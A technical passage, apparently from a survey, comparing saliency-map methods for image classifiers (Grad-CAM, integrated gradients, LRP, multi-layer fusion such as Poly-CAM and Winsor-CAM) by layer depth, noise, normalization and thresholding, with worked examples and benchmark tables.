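Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which both use one weight per channel, scored poorly at almost every depth and improved only near the last layer. At the input pixels, both highlighted edges in all four photographs, and their median score on VGG-19 was below that of a uniform map. With one weight per channel, a map can localize a class only if some channels already respond mainly to that class, but a channel that detects edges responds in all four photographs.

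Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer. It starts from a baseline, often with all activations at zero, and moves them together to their actual values. It averages each activation's derivative along the way and multiplies this average by the activation's total change. In the earlier example, where S = a + min(d, 3) and both activations equal 4, the derivative with respect to d is 1 for the first three quarters of the way and 0 after that. So d receives 0.75 × 4 = 3, the amount it adds to the score, whereas activation times gradient gives it 0.

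Activation times gradient improved just as steadily with depth in the grid test, even though it uses only the derivative at the end of this path. At the input pixels, both methods gave noisy maps, with positive values almost as likely outside the correct photograph as inside it. Occlusion also improved with depth.

LRP scored best overall, but Rao and colleagues found that its performance depended on γ, the gamma rule's extra weight for positive contributions. When γ was 0.01 or less, the maps localized poorly, especially at the input pixels. The maps localized well at every layer tested with the larger values they tried and with the positive-only rule.

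They attribute the difference to the signs of the contributions. A rule that suppresses negative contributions keeps relevance positive wherever it was positive at the last layer, so its distribution at the pixels depends largely on that at the last layer. LRP's high scores near the pixels therefore largely reflect the last layer's result. Negative contributions in the layers between also affect the class score, but they have little effect on the map.

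Maps from the plain derivative do not improve with depth in the same way. In networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative at the last layer is constant within each channel, so the map is uniform and always scores 0.25. The same happens with guided backpropagation. Activation times gradient avoids this because it multiplies the constant derivative by activations that differ between cells.

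The choice of method matters even at the last layer. On VGG-19, Layer-CAM and Ablation-CAM localized poorly for about half of the grids. Layer-CAM's result is consistent with its formula, which ignores evidence against the class.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

Researchers have usually computed Grad-CAM at the last layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, which makes Grad-CAM look far better. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last layer, along with activation times gradient and occlusion, the four methods scored about the same, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the layer where it was computed.

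In five of the seven networks, most of this agreement follows mathematically from the architecture. The ResNets, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet end in average pooling and one linear layer, so the derivative is constant along the integration path. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients then gives the same values as activation times gradient, which matches Grad-CAM there. The two VGG networks are more informative because three fully connected layers with ReLUs follow their last convolution. The methods performed similarly on VGG-19 too, and their scores correlated strongly across images.

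Last-layer maps score better but explain less of the network's computation. A final-layer map of ResNet-152 explains none of the 151 convolutions. It can show that the cells over one photograph contributed most to "beagle", but not which features of the photograph made these cells respond. An input-level map covers the whole computation on a fine grid, but Rao and colleagues found that such maps often localize poorly and are not very helpful to users. They describe the choice of layer as a trade-off that depends on what the user needs.

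A high score at the last layer still shows that the cells above the right photograph responded mostly to what was near them, even though their receptive fields are large enough to reach into other photographs in the grid. This supports the usual practice of drawing each cell at the matching position in the image, at least for telling one quarter of the image from another.

### Noise on the way back to the pixels

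Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) traced the derivatives of a class score backward through Inception v4 in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. At modules near the output, the derivatives in the background were relatively small. They grew as backpropagation multiplied them by each layer's weights, and in the pixel-level map even a plain background could appear bright.

Kim and colleagues attribute the noise in saliency maps to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. A derivative reaches a pixel only along paths on which every ReLU is active, so if the network suppressed the background in an early module, no noise could arise in the background. To test whether the background matters, they used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and marked the objects in 100 images by hand or with masks of the same kind. They then set activations at intermediate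 layers to zero in random order, either on the object or on the background, and recorded how far the correct class's score exceeded the next best score.

 

Removing activations on the object reduced this lead more than removing activations on the background. But the feature maps seemed to retain background and object features about equally often, though Kim and colleagues judged this only by eye. They interpret this to mean that the network computes many background responses that hardly affect its decision, and that the derivatives pass through them anyway.

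The noise may arise because the score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its derivatives can jump between two images that look identical. A competing explanation is that some of the scattered pixels matter to the network, which would make the noise informative.

Much of the noise cancels out when one averages over a neighborhood. Rao and colleagues blurred input-level maps with a Gaussian kernel K pixels wide, whose standard deviation is K/4. On VGG-19 with K = 257, the blurred maps from integrated gradients localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, although they cover the whole network. Blurring also made the two methods succeed and fail on the same images more often. The table gives the rank correlation between their localization scores and those of final-layer Grad-CAM, with the best of the kernel sizes tried:

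| Input-level method | VGG-19, original | VGG-19, blurred | ResNet-152, original | ResNet-152, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The best result, 0.78, required K = 129, which gives a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, twice the distance between neighboring cells in the last layer of VGG-19. This much blurring removes the fine detail that is the main reason to compute the map at the pixels.

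Blurring did little to improve input times gradient on ResNet-152, and Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was the reason. Batch normalization centers the activations around zero, which makes the sign of a layer's inputs, and so the sign of each contribution, close to random. VGG-19 normally has no batch normalization, and when they tested a version that does, blurring with larger kernels no longer brought a systematic improvement.

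### Checkerboard noise from strided layers

In saliency maps from hidden layers, some of the noise forms a regular checkerboard. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) traces this pattern to convolutions with a stride of 2, which ResNets use to shrink their feature maps.

Their example is a 16-by-16-pixel image in which every pixel equals 1, and a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and a last weight of −1. With a stride of 2, the filter covers squares that do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The derivative of the summed outputs is therefore 1 for three pixels in every square and −1 for the fourth. This gives the uniform image a saliency map with a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

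Convolutions with a stride of 2 in a ResNet usually have 3 by 3 filters, which overlap unevenly. Away from the edges, one cell in every square of four is multiplied by a single weight, two cells by two weights each, and the last by four. The shortcut around such a convolution usually has a filter of width 1 and a stride of 2, so it reads one cell in four and passes no derivative to the other three. Max-pooling can produce a similar pattern because it also selects one cell in each square. Rao and colleagues saw this pattern from max-pooling in derivative maps at the last layer of VGG-19.

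Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which leave the network's first strided convolution as it is:

- The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear reduction of the grid between them. Training adjusts these new layers until their output matches that of the layer they replace, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
- The backward hook changes only backpropagation. It shifts the derivatives by zero or one cell in each direction, which gives four versions, and averages them.
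- The forward hook runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs, so that the derivatives come out smooth without further changes.

They measured noise as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring cells after rescaling the map. The reductions below are averages for derivative maps over four networks, and the accuracies are for ImageNet:

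| Remedy | Reduction in total variation | Accuracy of ResNet-34 | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.29% | 76.15% |
| Bilinear surrogate | 12.6% | 73.12% | 76.05% |
| Backward hook | 19.5% | 73.29% | 76.15% |
| Forward hook | 21.8% | 53.25% | 73.00% |

The forward hook gives the smoothest maps, but it changes the network so much that ResNet-34 loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. The backward hook does not change the class scores, so it cannot affect accuracy, but its map no longer consists of the network's true derivatives.

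Smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. Herdt and colleagues tested maps from DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value for a reference image. They used deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of their brightness on the map. With the surrogate, the insertion score improved by 2.1% on average, but the deletion score got 11.8% worse. With the backward hook, the insertion score improved by 0.8% and the deletion score got 16.2% worse.

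They suggest that the original network's strided convolutions may really make it depend on some positions more than others. If so, the checkerboard partly reflects how the network works, and removing it makes the map easier to read but somewhat less faithful. They recommend starting with the backward hook, which needs no training, then training a surrogate if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

### A finer grid from a shorter network

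Another way to get a finer map is to end the network earlier, as in the shortened GoogLeNet that Zhou and colleagues trained in 2015. They had cut it after inception4e, the seventh of its nine Inception modules, and added a new convolution before the pooling. CAM maps from the two networks gave these results on the validation set:

| | Original GoogLeNet | Shortened GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 |
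| Top-5 localization error | 49.3% | 43.0% |
| Top-5 classification error | 11.3% | 13.2% |

A localization counts as correct only if the network also names the right class among its five guesses. The shortened network did this for fewer images than the original (86.8% versus 88.7%), but it still localized more images correctly (57.0% versus 50.7%). Among images with the right class in the top five, the share with a correct box rose from 57% to 66%.

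Zhou and colleagues attribute the original network's weaker localization to its coarse grid. This is plausible, but the shortened network also lacks two modules, has smaller receptive fields, contains a new convolution and received additional training. Any of these differences could affect where its feature maps respond.

They also trained the shortened networks from scratch and got similar performance, so the additional training alone probably does not explain the gain. In another test, they compared two versions of AlexNet without its fully connected layers, one of which had extra convolutions before the pooling. The extra convolutions lowered the localization error from 52.2% to 49.5% and the classification error from 26.3% to 20.9%. Among correctly classified images, the share with correct boxes stayed about the same (65% without the extra convolutions, 64% with them). In AlexNet, at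 least, the extra convolutions improved classification but not the placement of boxes.

The type of pooling also affected localization. With the same grid but max-pooling over the whole grid instead of average pooling, the shortened GoogLeNet had a localization error of 45.3%. An average rises when more of the object produces a response, while a maximum depends only on the strongest cell, so average pooling encourages feature maps that cover the whole object. The finer grid is still the most likely main cause of the improvement over the original network, but no experiment in the paper changed only the grid.

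### When an earlier module gives the better map

Most methods in the grid test localized best at the last layer, but later comparisons include exceptions. In 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compared maps from the stages of a ResNet-18. These maps show how the influence of a training image lines up with that of a test image. They became smoother with depth and kept highlighting the same object through the first three stages. At the fourth and last stage, the focus on the object weakened and the brightest area spread over more of the image.

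The architecture probably explains this result. After the last stage, only average pooling and a linear layer remain, so the derivatives barely differ from one cell to another, as in the grid test. Because these maps don't multiply the derivatives by the activations, the result may not apply to Grad-CAM or HiResCAM at the same stage. It is also based on a visual comparison of a few examples.

*CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) computed maps at every layer of several networks and scored their faithfulness with a measure called ROAD. ROAD blurs the image regions that are brightest or dimmest in the map and compares the effects on the classifier's confidence. For ResNet-152 on a photograph of a bear, the score was about 0.4 in the early layers, then dropped, and later peaked at 0.473 near the end of the network.

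The early maps scored high on faithfulness even though they would have been of little use for finding the bear. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, these maps marked many small spots throughout the image, and blurring all of those spots made the image hard to classify.

They also compared the last layer with the best-scoring layer. In DenseNet-169, the last layer scored slightly lower than the best for HiResCAM on the bear (0.452 against 0.463) and much lower for Eigen-CAM on a dog in another photograph (0.124 against 0.334). In ResNet-152, the final layer scored almost zero, but this is probably weak evidence about depth, because the software also computed maps at pooling and fully connected layers whose outputs have no usable grid. The published comparison covers only two photographs, and choosing the best of many layers after seeing their scores favors the earlier layers by chance alone.

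The same caution applies to the comparison by Herdt and colleagues, who had many hidden layers to choose from but only one input layer. A hidden layer gave the best result in six of eight cases (four networks with two tests each). On ResNet-50, the best hidden-layer map reached an insertion score of 0.706, and the best deletion score (lower is better) was 0.044. Grad-CAM at the last layer scored 0.684 on insertion and 0.147 on deletion. Both the layer and the method differ, so these scores do not isolate the effect of depth.

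Their tissue images show more directly what an earlier module can add. They used a segmentation network, built on a ResNet-34, that marks tumors on microscope slides. At the pixels, its map consisted of edges and noise. After the first stage, with the surrogate in place, the map highlighted individual cell nuclei, and after the second and third stages, it highlighted structures formed by groups of cells. At the last stage, the map covered the whole tumor, which the network's own output already showed.

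## Combining maps from several layers

*Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019) describes a trade-off similar to the one on the tissue slides, but for a ResNet-101 and photographs. Maps from shallow layers followed edges well but also highlighted patches of noise, while maps from deep layers were blurred but better placed. A fused map is meant to combine the outlines from the shallow layers with the position from the deep ones.

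Early activations contain less usable information about the class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer they used in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and its accuracy generally rose with depth. But an early map can be class-specific if its derivatives carry information back from the later layers, and Lee and colleagues obtained such maps with Relevance-CAM.

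How much worse a map from an earlier layer is therefore depends on the method. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) measured this with the average drop, the percentage by which the class probability falls when the network is given only the highlighted parts of the image. From the deepest to the shallowest of three layers, the average drop rose from 45% to 84% for Grad-CAM, but only from 24% to 31% for Layer-CAM. This favors using Layer-CAM to produce the maps that will be combined.

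### Maxima, sums and products

All the recipes first enlarge the maps to a common size. If M_l is the map of layer l and γ_l is a weight for that layer, there are three common ways to combine them at each position:

Maximum = max over l of M_l

Sum = Σ_l γ_l × M_l

Product = Π_l M_l^γ_l

Jiang and colleagues take the maximum of Layer-CAM maps from several stages. Early maps have small values, which would rarely win, so they first scale these maps up:

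scaled M = tanh(γ × M / max M)

With γ = 2, the brightest cell of an early map becomes 0.96, and a cell half as bright becomes 0.76. The scaling therefore raises the whole map and brings its weaker cells closer to its strongest.

This creates a problem, which two cells and two layers are enough to show. Suppose the late layer clearly favors the left cell, while the early layer has only weak values and slightly favors the right cell. In the table, rescaling means dividing each map by its maximum, without the tanh, and the product uses a weight of 1/2 for each layer:

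| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Late layer | 8 | 2 |
| Early layer | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the original maps | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Maximum after rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| Product after rescaling | 0.71 | 0.5 |

After rescaling, the maximum makes both cells equally bright, although the right cell's value is a quarter of the left cell's in the late layer and close to zero in the early layer. Without rescaling, the early layer barely affects the sum. The product avoids this problem because multiplying one layer's map by a constant multiplies the whole product by a constant. The left cell is therefore 1.41 times as bright as the right one with or without rescaling. But a cell that is zero in any layer is also zero in the product, so noise in an early map can leave gaps in the highlighted object.

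An early map can have small values because it has more cells, even when the evidence isn't weak, which is an argument for some rescaling. The first block of VGG-16 has 256 times as many cells as the fifth, so if both maps had the same total, the average cell in the first would have 1/256 of the value. Multiplying each map by its number of cells would correct for this. Dividing each map by its maximum instead sets its brightest cell to 1, whatever the map's total.

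Even with sensible weights, a fused value is hard to interpret. HiResCAM's value at a cell is the rate at which the class score initially falls as one scales down that cell's activations, but a sum over five layers has no such meaning. The layers also work in sequence, so evidence in an early layer affects the score only through the later ones, and adding their maps counts some of it twice. This matters less if the map is only used to locate the object. Jiang and colleagues, who wanted better outlines, tested their fused maps on localization and segmentation.

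### NormGrad and weights for each layer

Rebuffi and colleagues tested sums and products with several saliency methods, including their own, NormGrad. NormGrad inserts an imaginary identity layer after the chosen module. This layer passes on its input unchanged, so the network's output stays the same. NormGrad then calculates how much each cell would contribute to the change in this layer's weights during a training step.

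Let x be the list of activations at one cell and g the list of derivatives there. If the identity layer has one scaling factor per channel, the cell's contribution is the list of products g_k x_k. Adding these up gives activation times gradient. If the identity layer is instead a convolution of width 1, the contribution is a table of all products of one derivative with one activation. The size of this table (its Frobenius norm) is simply

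NormGrad = ‖g‖ × ‖x‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list as a vector. Take the earlier cell with activations 2 and 3 and derivatives 1 and −1. Activation times gradient gives −1, whereas NormGrad gives √2 × √13, or about 5.1. NormGrad thus treats evidence against the class like evidence for it. A variant, selective NormGrad, keeps only the positive products g_k x_k and takes the length of that list, which gives 2 here, the same as Layer-CAM.

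To combine layers, Rebuffi and colleagues tried four kinds of weight: equal weights, weights that grow linearly with depth, the accuracy of the linear classifier trained on each layer, and the spread of the layer's average activations across images. They used the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. The images were the 4,952 test photographs of Pascal VOC 2007. The table shows the hit rates in percent on the difficult subset, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present:

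| Method | ResNet-50, best single layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best single layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 72.2 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Fusion helped two of these methods on both networks. It did not help NormGrad, and it lowered Grad-CAM's score by six points on VGG-16. Five other methods improved in only two of ten comparisons. On the full set of images, the gains for activation times gradient and selective NormGrad were at most 1.3 points.

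The results depended heavily on the weights. On the difficult images with VGG-16, a product weighted by classifier accuracy raised the hit rate of activation times gradient by 2.9 points, and a product with equal weights raised it by 0.5. A sum weighted by spread lowered it by 7.2 points. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that spread depends on the absolute size of a layer's activations, which can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the class. Weighting by classifier accuracy avoids this problem and gives less weight to layers with little class information. The product with these weights beat the best single layer in every comparison for both activation times gradient and selective NormGrad, so the gain does not depend on choosing the best recipe after seeing the results. The gain is limited to localization by the map's brightest point.

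### Adding up every layer

*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and limits how much any layer can dominate. A layer's importance is the average of its channel weights α_k, or zero if that average is negative. The method winsorizes these importances, lowering any above a chosen percentile p to the value at that percentile. It then rescales the positive importances to between 0.1 and 1 and uses them as weights in a sum of the maps.

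Their main test used a DenseNet-121 and photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 that contain a single class. They turned each map into a region with an automatic threshold and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the object, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. They also ran insertion and deletion tests. The results for correctly classified images were:

| Map | IoU | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
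|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 | 0.442 | 0.643 | 0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 50 | 0.445 | 0.640 | 0.211 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each image | 0.468 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

The last row contains the paper's headline figures. Wall and colleagues got them by choosing p separately for each image and each measure. For IoU, they used the object's true outline to choose it. They present the figures as an upper bound, the result a user might reach by adjusting p by hand. But a user does not know the outline in advance, and the competing methods' results involved no such choice.

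With one fixed p for all images, Winsor-CAM's IoU still beats Grad-CAM's, but most of that gain comes from averaging. At p = 0, the method lowers all positive importances to the same value, so it becomes a plain average that leaves out layers with no positive importance. This average reaches an IoU of 0.442, and no other fixed p adds more than 0.003. On insertion and deletion, the plain average does slightly better than every fixed p.

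DenseNet-121 was also the most favorable of the six networks for combining maps. In the other five, the plain average had a lower IoU than the last layer alone. The largest drop was in EfficientNet-B0, from 0.398 to 0.280. Early layers contributed little even in DenseNet-121. With p chosen for each image, combining maps from the last two of its four dense blocks gave an IoU of 0.465, and using all layers gave 0.468.

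On medical images, Winsor-CAM improved localization but worsened one of two measures of faithfulness. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of the bowel with and without polyps, it raised the IoU from 0.081 to 0.293 and the insertion score from 0.734 to 0.928. The deletion score got much worse, rising from 0.360 to 0.664, even though Wall and colleagues again chose the best p for each image. This means that the classifier's confidence fell more slowly when pixels were blacked out in order of their brightness on the fused map, starting with the brightest.

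An earlier method, LI-Map, adds up filtered derivative maps from all activation layers. In *Gradient Mask*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew a box around the brightest 15% of pixels and compared it with the object's true box. LI-Map's IoU was 0.50 on Pascal VOC 2007, against 0.44 for Grad-CAM, and 0.49 against 0.46 on ImageNet. LI-Map also localized objects better, then, but the two methods differ in filtering as well as in the number of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fusion.

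*Combi-CAM* (Faget, Lisani and Colom, 2026) uses the simplest method, adding up the Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of an EfficientNet-B4 that estimates where a photograph was taken. For an aerial view of Paris, the fused map marks the Eiffel Tower and other buildings more precisely than last-layer Grad-CAM. For a replica of the tower in Madrid, which the network placed in Paris, it mostly highlights the tower itself. The paper shows a handful of such examples and no measurements, so it demonstrates only that the maps look better.

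Faget and colleagues warn against comparing heatmaps from different blocks after rescaling each to the same color range. In the Paris photograph, the largest Grad-CAM value peaked at block 22 and was far lower in the last block. Their formula adds the maps without rescaling, so blocks with large values dominate the sum. They conclude that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block does. This does not follow, because earlier blocks can affect the network's answer only through the last block's output. A high peak may just mean that a block's evidence is concentrated in fewer cells.

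Adding maps can also improve a score just by making more of the image bright. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), which combines gradient-based and region-based maps rather than maps from different layers, reports an average drop of only 6.2% on images of plant diseases and maps that cover more of the target. Greater coverage can lower the average drop by itself, because a map at full brightness everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score a perfect zero.

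### Letting the last layer set the brightness

*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) uses early layers only to refine the last layer's map, to avoid giving weak layers too much brightness. The method enlarges the last layer's map to the grid of the next earlier layer. It then divides each value in the earlier layer's own map by the average of its small block of cells, and multiplies the two maps together. It repeats these steps back to the first layers.

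Suppose a cell in the late map has the value 0.5, and the four earlier cells at the same position have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 2, 0, 0 and 0. The average is still 0.5. If the early values had been 400, 0, 0 and 0, the result would have been the same. The late layer thus determines how bright the area is, and the early layer determines where the brightness lies within it. (Bilinear enlargement makes this approximate in practice.)

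The channel weights come from masking the image, without derivatives. One variant uses the weights of Score-CAM, an earlier method that shows the network only the parts of the image where a channel is active and records the class probability. A second variant, marked ±, also measures how far the probability falls when those parts are hidden. Englebert and colleagues compared the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a blurred image as the starting point for insertion and the end point for deletion:

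| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Score-CAM, last layer | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Layer-CAM, fused | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM, Score-CAM weights | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Poly-CAM ± | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

These are small gains in faithfulness, as far as insertion and deletion measure it. The second and fourth rows give the closest test of fusion itself because they use nearly the same channel weights. Fusion improved deletion by 0.02 on both networks and insertion by 0.02 on ResNet-50, but it lowered insertion by 0.01 on VGG-16. Fused Layer-CAM beat Grad-CAM on deletion but not on insertion, and Englebert and colleagues found that the derivatives made its maps noisier than Poly-CAM's.

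They caution that partly blurred images do not look like natural ones, and they recommend inspecting the maps by eye as the final standard. However, a viewer can judge only the maps' sharpness and position, not their faithfulness to the classifier.

### Enlarging the image instead

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, argue against combining layers at all. Early layers are not specific enough to the class, there are too many possible combinations to search, and Rebuffi and colleagues had found that fusion can make maps worse. CAMERAS gets a finer grid from the last convolutional layer alone by showing the network larger copies of the image:

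1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, from 224 to about 1,000 pixels per side.
2. Run the network on each copy, and discard the copy if the predicted class changes.
3. Record the last layer's activations and derivatives, and resize both to the original image.
4. Average the activations over all remaining copies, and average the derivatives separately.
5. Multiply the two averages cell by cell, add up the channels, and set negative sums to zero.

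In a ResNet, the last layer has 7 by 7 cells for the original image and about 32 by 32 for the largest copy. Jalwana and colleagues also want to preserve the differences between derivatives that Grad-CAM averages away. But at the output of a ResNet's last stage, the derivative is constant within each channel, so there are no differences to preserve. The derivatives averaged over the copies are constant too, so the result is a CAM map computed from averaged activations. Any improvement with a ResNet must therefore come from the enlarged copies.

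The hit rate in the Pointing Game rose clearly on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, it rose slightly on one dataset and fell slightly on the other. The table gives hit rates in percent for all images in Pascal VOC 2007 and in COCO 2014, a larger collection of everyday scenes:

| Map | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
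| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. They also propose scoring a map by multiplying the image by it, recording the classifier's probability for the correct class, and dividing that probability by the map's average brightness. With a ResNet on ImageNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33. This measure tests the classifier's output as well as the map's position, but it strongly favors small maps. A map that gives a probability of 0.8 with an average brightness of 0.4 scores 2, while one that gives a probability of 0.4 with an average brightness of 0.1 scores 4.

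CAMERAS combines information from copies of the image at several sizes instead of from several layers. In an enlarged copy, each cell's receptive field covers a smaller part of the scene, and the network may recognize small objects more easily because they appear larger. Checking that the predicted class stays the same rules out the worst cases, but the network may still use different features at different sizes. A sharp detail in the map may therefore come from a feature that the network used in a resized copy but did not use in the original.

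## Turning bright areas into regions of interest

The localization errors and IoU values in the previous sections score boxes and regions that researchers extracted from saliency maps. They usually decide whether to keep negative values, then rescale the map, enlarge it to the size of the image, keep the pixels above a threshold, pick one connected patch, and use that patch as a mask or draw a box around it. Each step can change the region, even though none of them runs the classifier again.

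### Negative values

Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, while CAM keeps them. A positive threshold removes them from the region in either case, so this choice alone changes little. Also dropping negative numbers earlier, before adding up the channels, matters more.

*LID 2020* (2020), a report on a competition in learning from imperfect labels, describes how a team from Seoul National University set negative channel weights to zero. The team reasoned that channels with negative weights often respond inside the object, where they cancel positive evidence and shrink the region to a small part of the object. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) tested the same step on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found that it generally improved localization for both CAM and Grad-CAM.

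In some networks, the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights respond in almost the same places. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) computed a separate map from each group. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, boxes from the positive map matched the annotated object in 61.0% of ImageNet photographs, and boxes from the negative map in 61.2%. With RepLKNet, whose filters are up to 31 cells wide, the figures were 60.1% and 7.4%.

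In ConvNeXt, much of the evidence against a class lies on the same object as the evidence for it. Dropping the negative weights can produce a fuller region, but the map then omits evidence that still affects the class score.

### Normalization

The largest value in a map can differ greatly from one image to the next, so a fixed threshold needs a common scale. The two usual formulas are

Max normalization = M / max M

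Min-max normalization = (M − min M) / (max M − min M)

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that the second formula fails when a map contains one unusually low value. Suppose the object has a value of 0.40 and the background 0.02:

| Lowest value in the map | Background after max normalization | Background after min-max normalization |
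|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

In the second row, a single dark cell raises the whole background far above a threshold of 0.2, so the region covers nearly the entire image. Kim and colleagues report that such maps are not rare.

An unusually high value causes the opposite problem, because it makes the rest of the map look dim. The Seoul team regarded the maximum as an unstable reference for this reason and used a percentile instead. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, called PaS, one subtracts the minimum and divides by the 90th percentile. Their own formula, inferior value removal (IVR), keeps the maximum but replaces the minimum with a low percentile P of the map's values:

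IVR = (M − P) / (max M − P)

All four formulas only shift and stretch the values, so they never change which of two pixels in an image is brighter. If researchers chose the best threshold for each image separately, all four would give the same region. Normalization matters because they apply one threshold to thousands of images.

### From cells to pixels

The last layer of a ResNet has 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square. Bilinear interpolation places each cell's value at the center of its square and changes it steadily toward the centers of the neighboring cells.

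Suppose one cell has the value 1 and all others are 0. A threshold of 0.2 then gives a region about 51 pixels wide with an area of about 1,960 pixels, almost twice that of the cell's square. A threshold of 0.5 gives a region 32 pixels wide with an area of about 630 pixels. The network produced a single number for this part of the image, so the smooth outline comes entirely from the interpolation and the threshold.

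Keeping negative values can also shrink the region. At a threshold of 0.2, the region extends about 26 pixels to the right of the bright cell's center if the next cell is 0, but only 13 pixels if that cell is −1 and its negative value is kept.

Interpolation can also put the region in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues expected each channel to respond to a pattern somewhere in the cell's receptive field, which is much wider than the cell's square, but they drew the response at the cell's position. If the pattern is a beak 60 pixels to the left of the cell's center, the bright spot on the enlarged map appears 60 pixels to the right of the beak, and changing the threshold can't correct this. The grid test suggests that most such displacements are moderate, but its quarters were 224 pixels wide, and outlining a small object requires far more precision.

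In the brain scans from *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), the regions generally covered the tumors, but their outlines differed from the annotated ones, mainly because the maps were coarse. More interpolation cannot correct this, since it adds pixels without adding information about where the response came from.

### Choosing a threshold

Zhou and colleagues kept all pixels above 20% of the map's maximum value, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% for Grad-CAM. Both rules depend on the single brightest value in the map.

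Other rules set a threshold using the distribution of all the map's values. In *Classification-Specific Parts for Improving Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, Korsch, Bodesheim and Denzler (2019) looked for details that distinguish similar bird species or car models, and discarded every pixel below the map's mean. They found that Otsu's method performed about as well.

Otsu's method looks for the threshold that best separates the values into a dim group and a bright group. If w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups, and m₀ and m₁ are the groups' means, it picks the threshold that maximizes

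w₀ × w₁ × (m₁ − m₀)²

This is the between-group variance, which *OASIC* (2026) maximizes to find covered parts of objects in a map of visual anomalies. *No Masks Needed* (2025) applies the method to relevance maps of medical images and describes it as minimizing the variance within the groups. The two descriptions are equivalent because the within-group and between-group variances add up to the total variance, which does not depend on the threshold.

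A third kind of rule keeps a fixed share of the pixels. Jiang and colleagues kept the brightest 15% when they tested LI-Map. This can give a very different region from Grad-CAM's rule, which sets the threshold at 15% of the maximum. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps all pixels above the median, which is usually half of them. Network Dissection, a method for naming what channels respond to, also keeps a fixed share, but calculates it over a whole dataset.

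Ten values are enough to compare these rules:

1.00, 0.62, 0.35, 0.22, 0.18, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0

The last column of the table shows what happens when the highest value doubles to 2.00 and the other nine stay the same:

| Rule | Threshold | Values kept | Values kept with a peak of 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the maximum | 0.15 | 6 | 3 |
| Median | 0.17 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% of the maximum | 0.20 | 4 | 2 |
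| Mean | 0.277 | 3 | 2 |
| Otsu's method | between 0.35 and 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| Brightest tenth | between 0.62 and 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Otsu's method keeps two values in the bright group because the quantity it maximizes is 0.071 for two values, compared with 0.058 for one and 0.062 for three.

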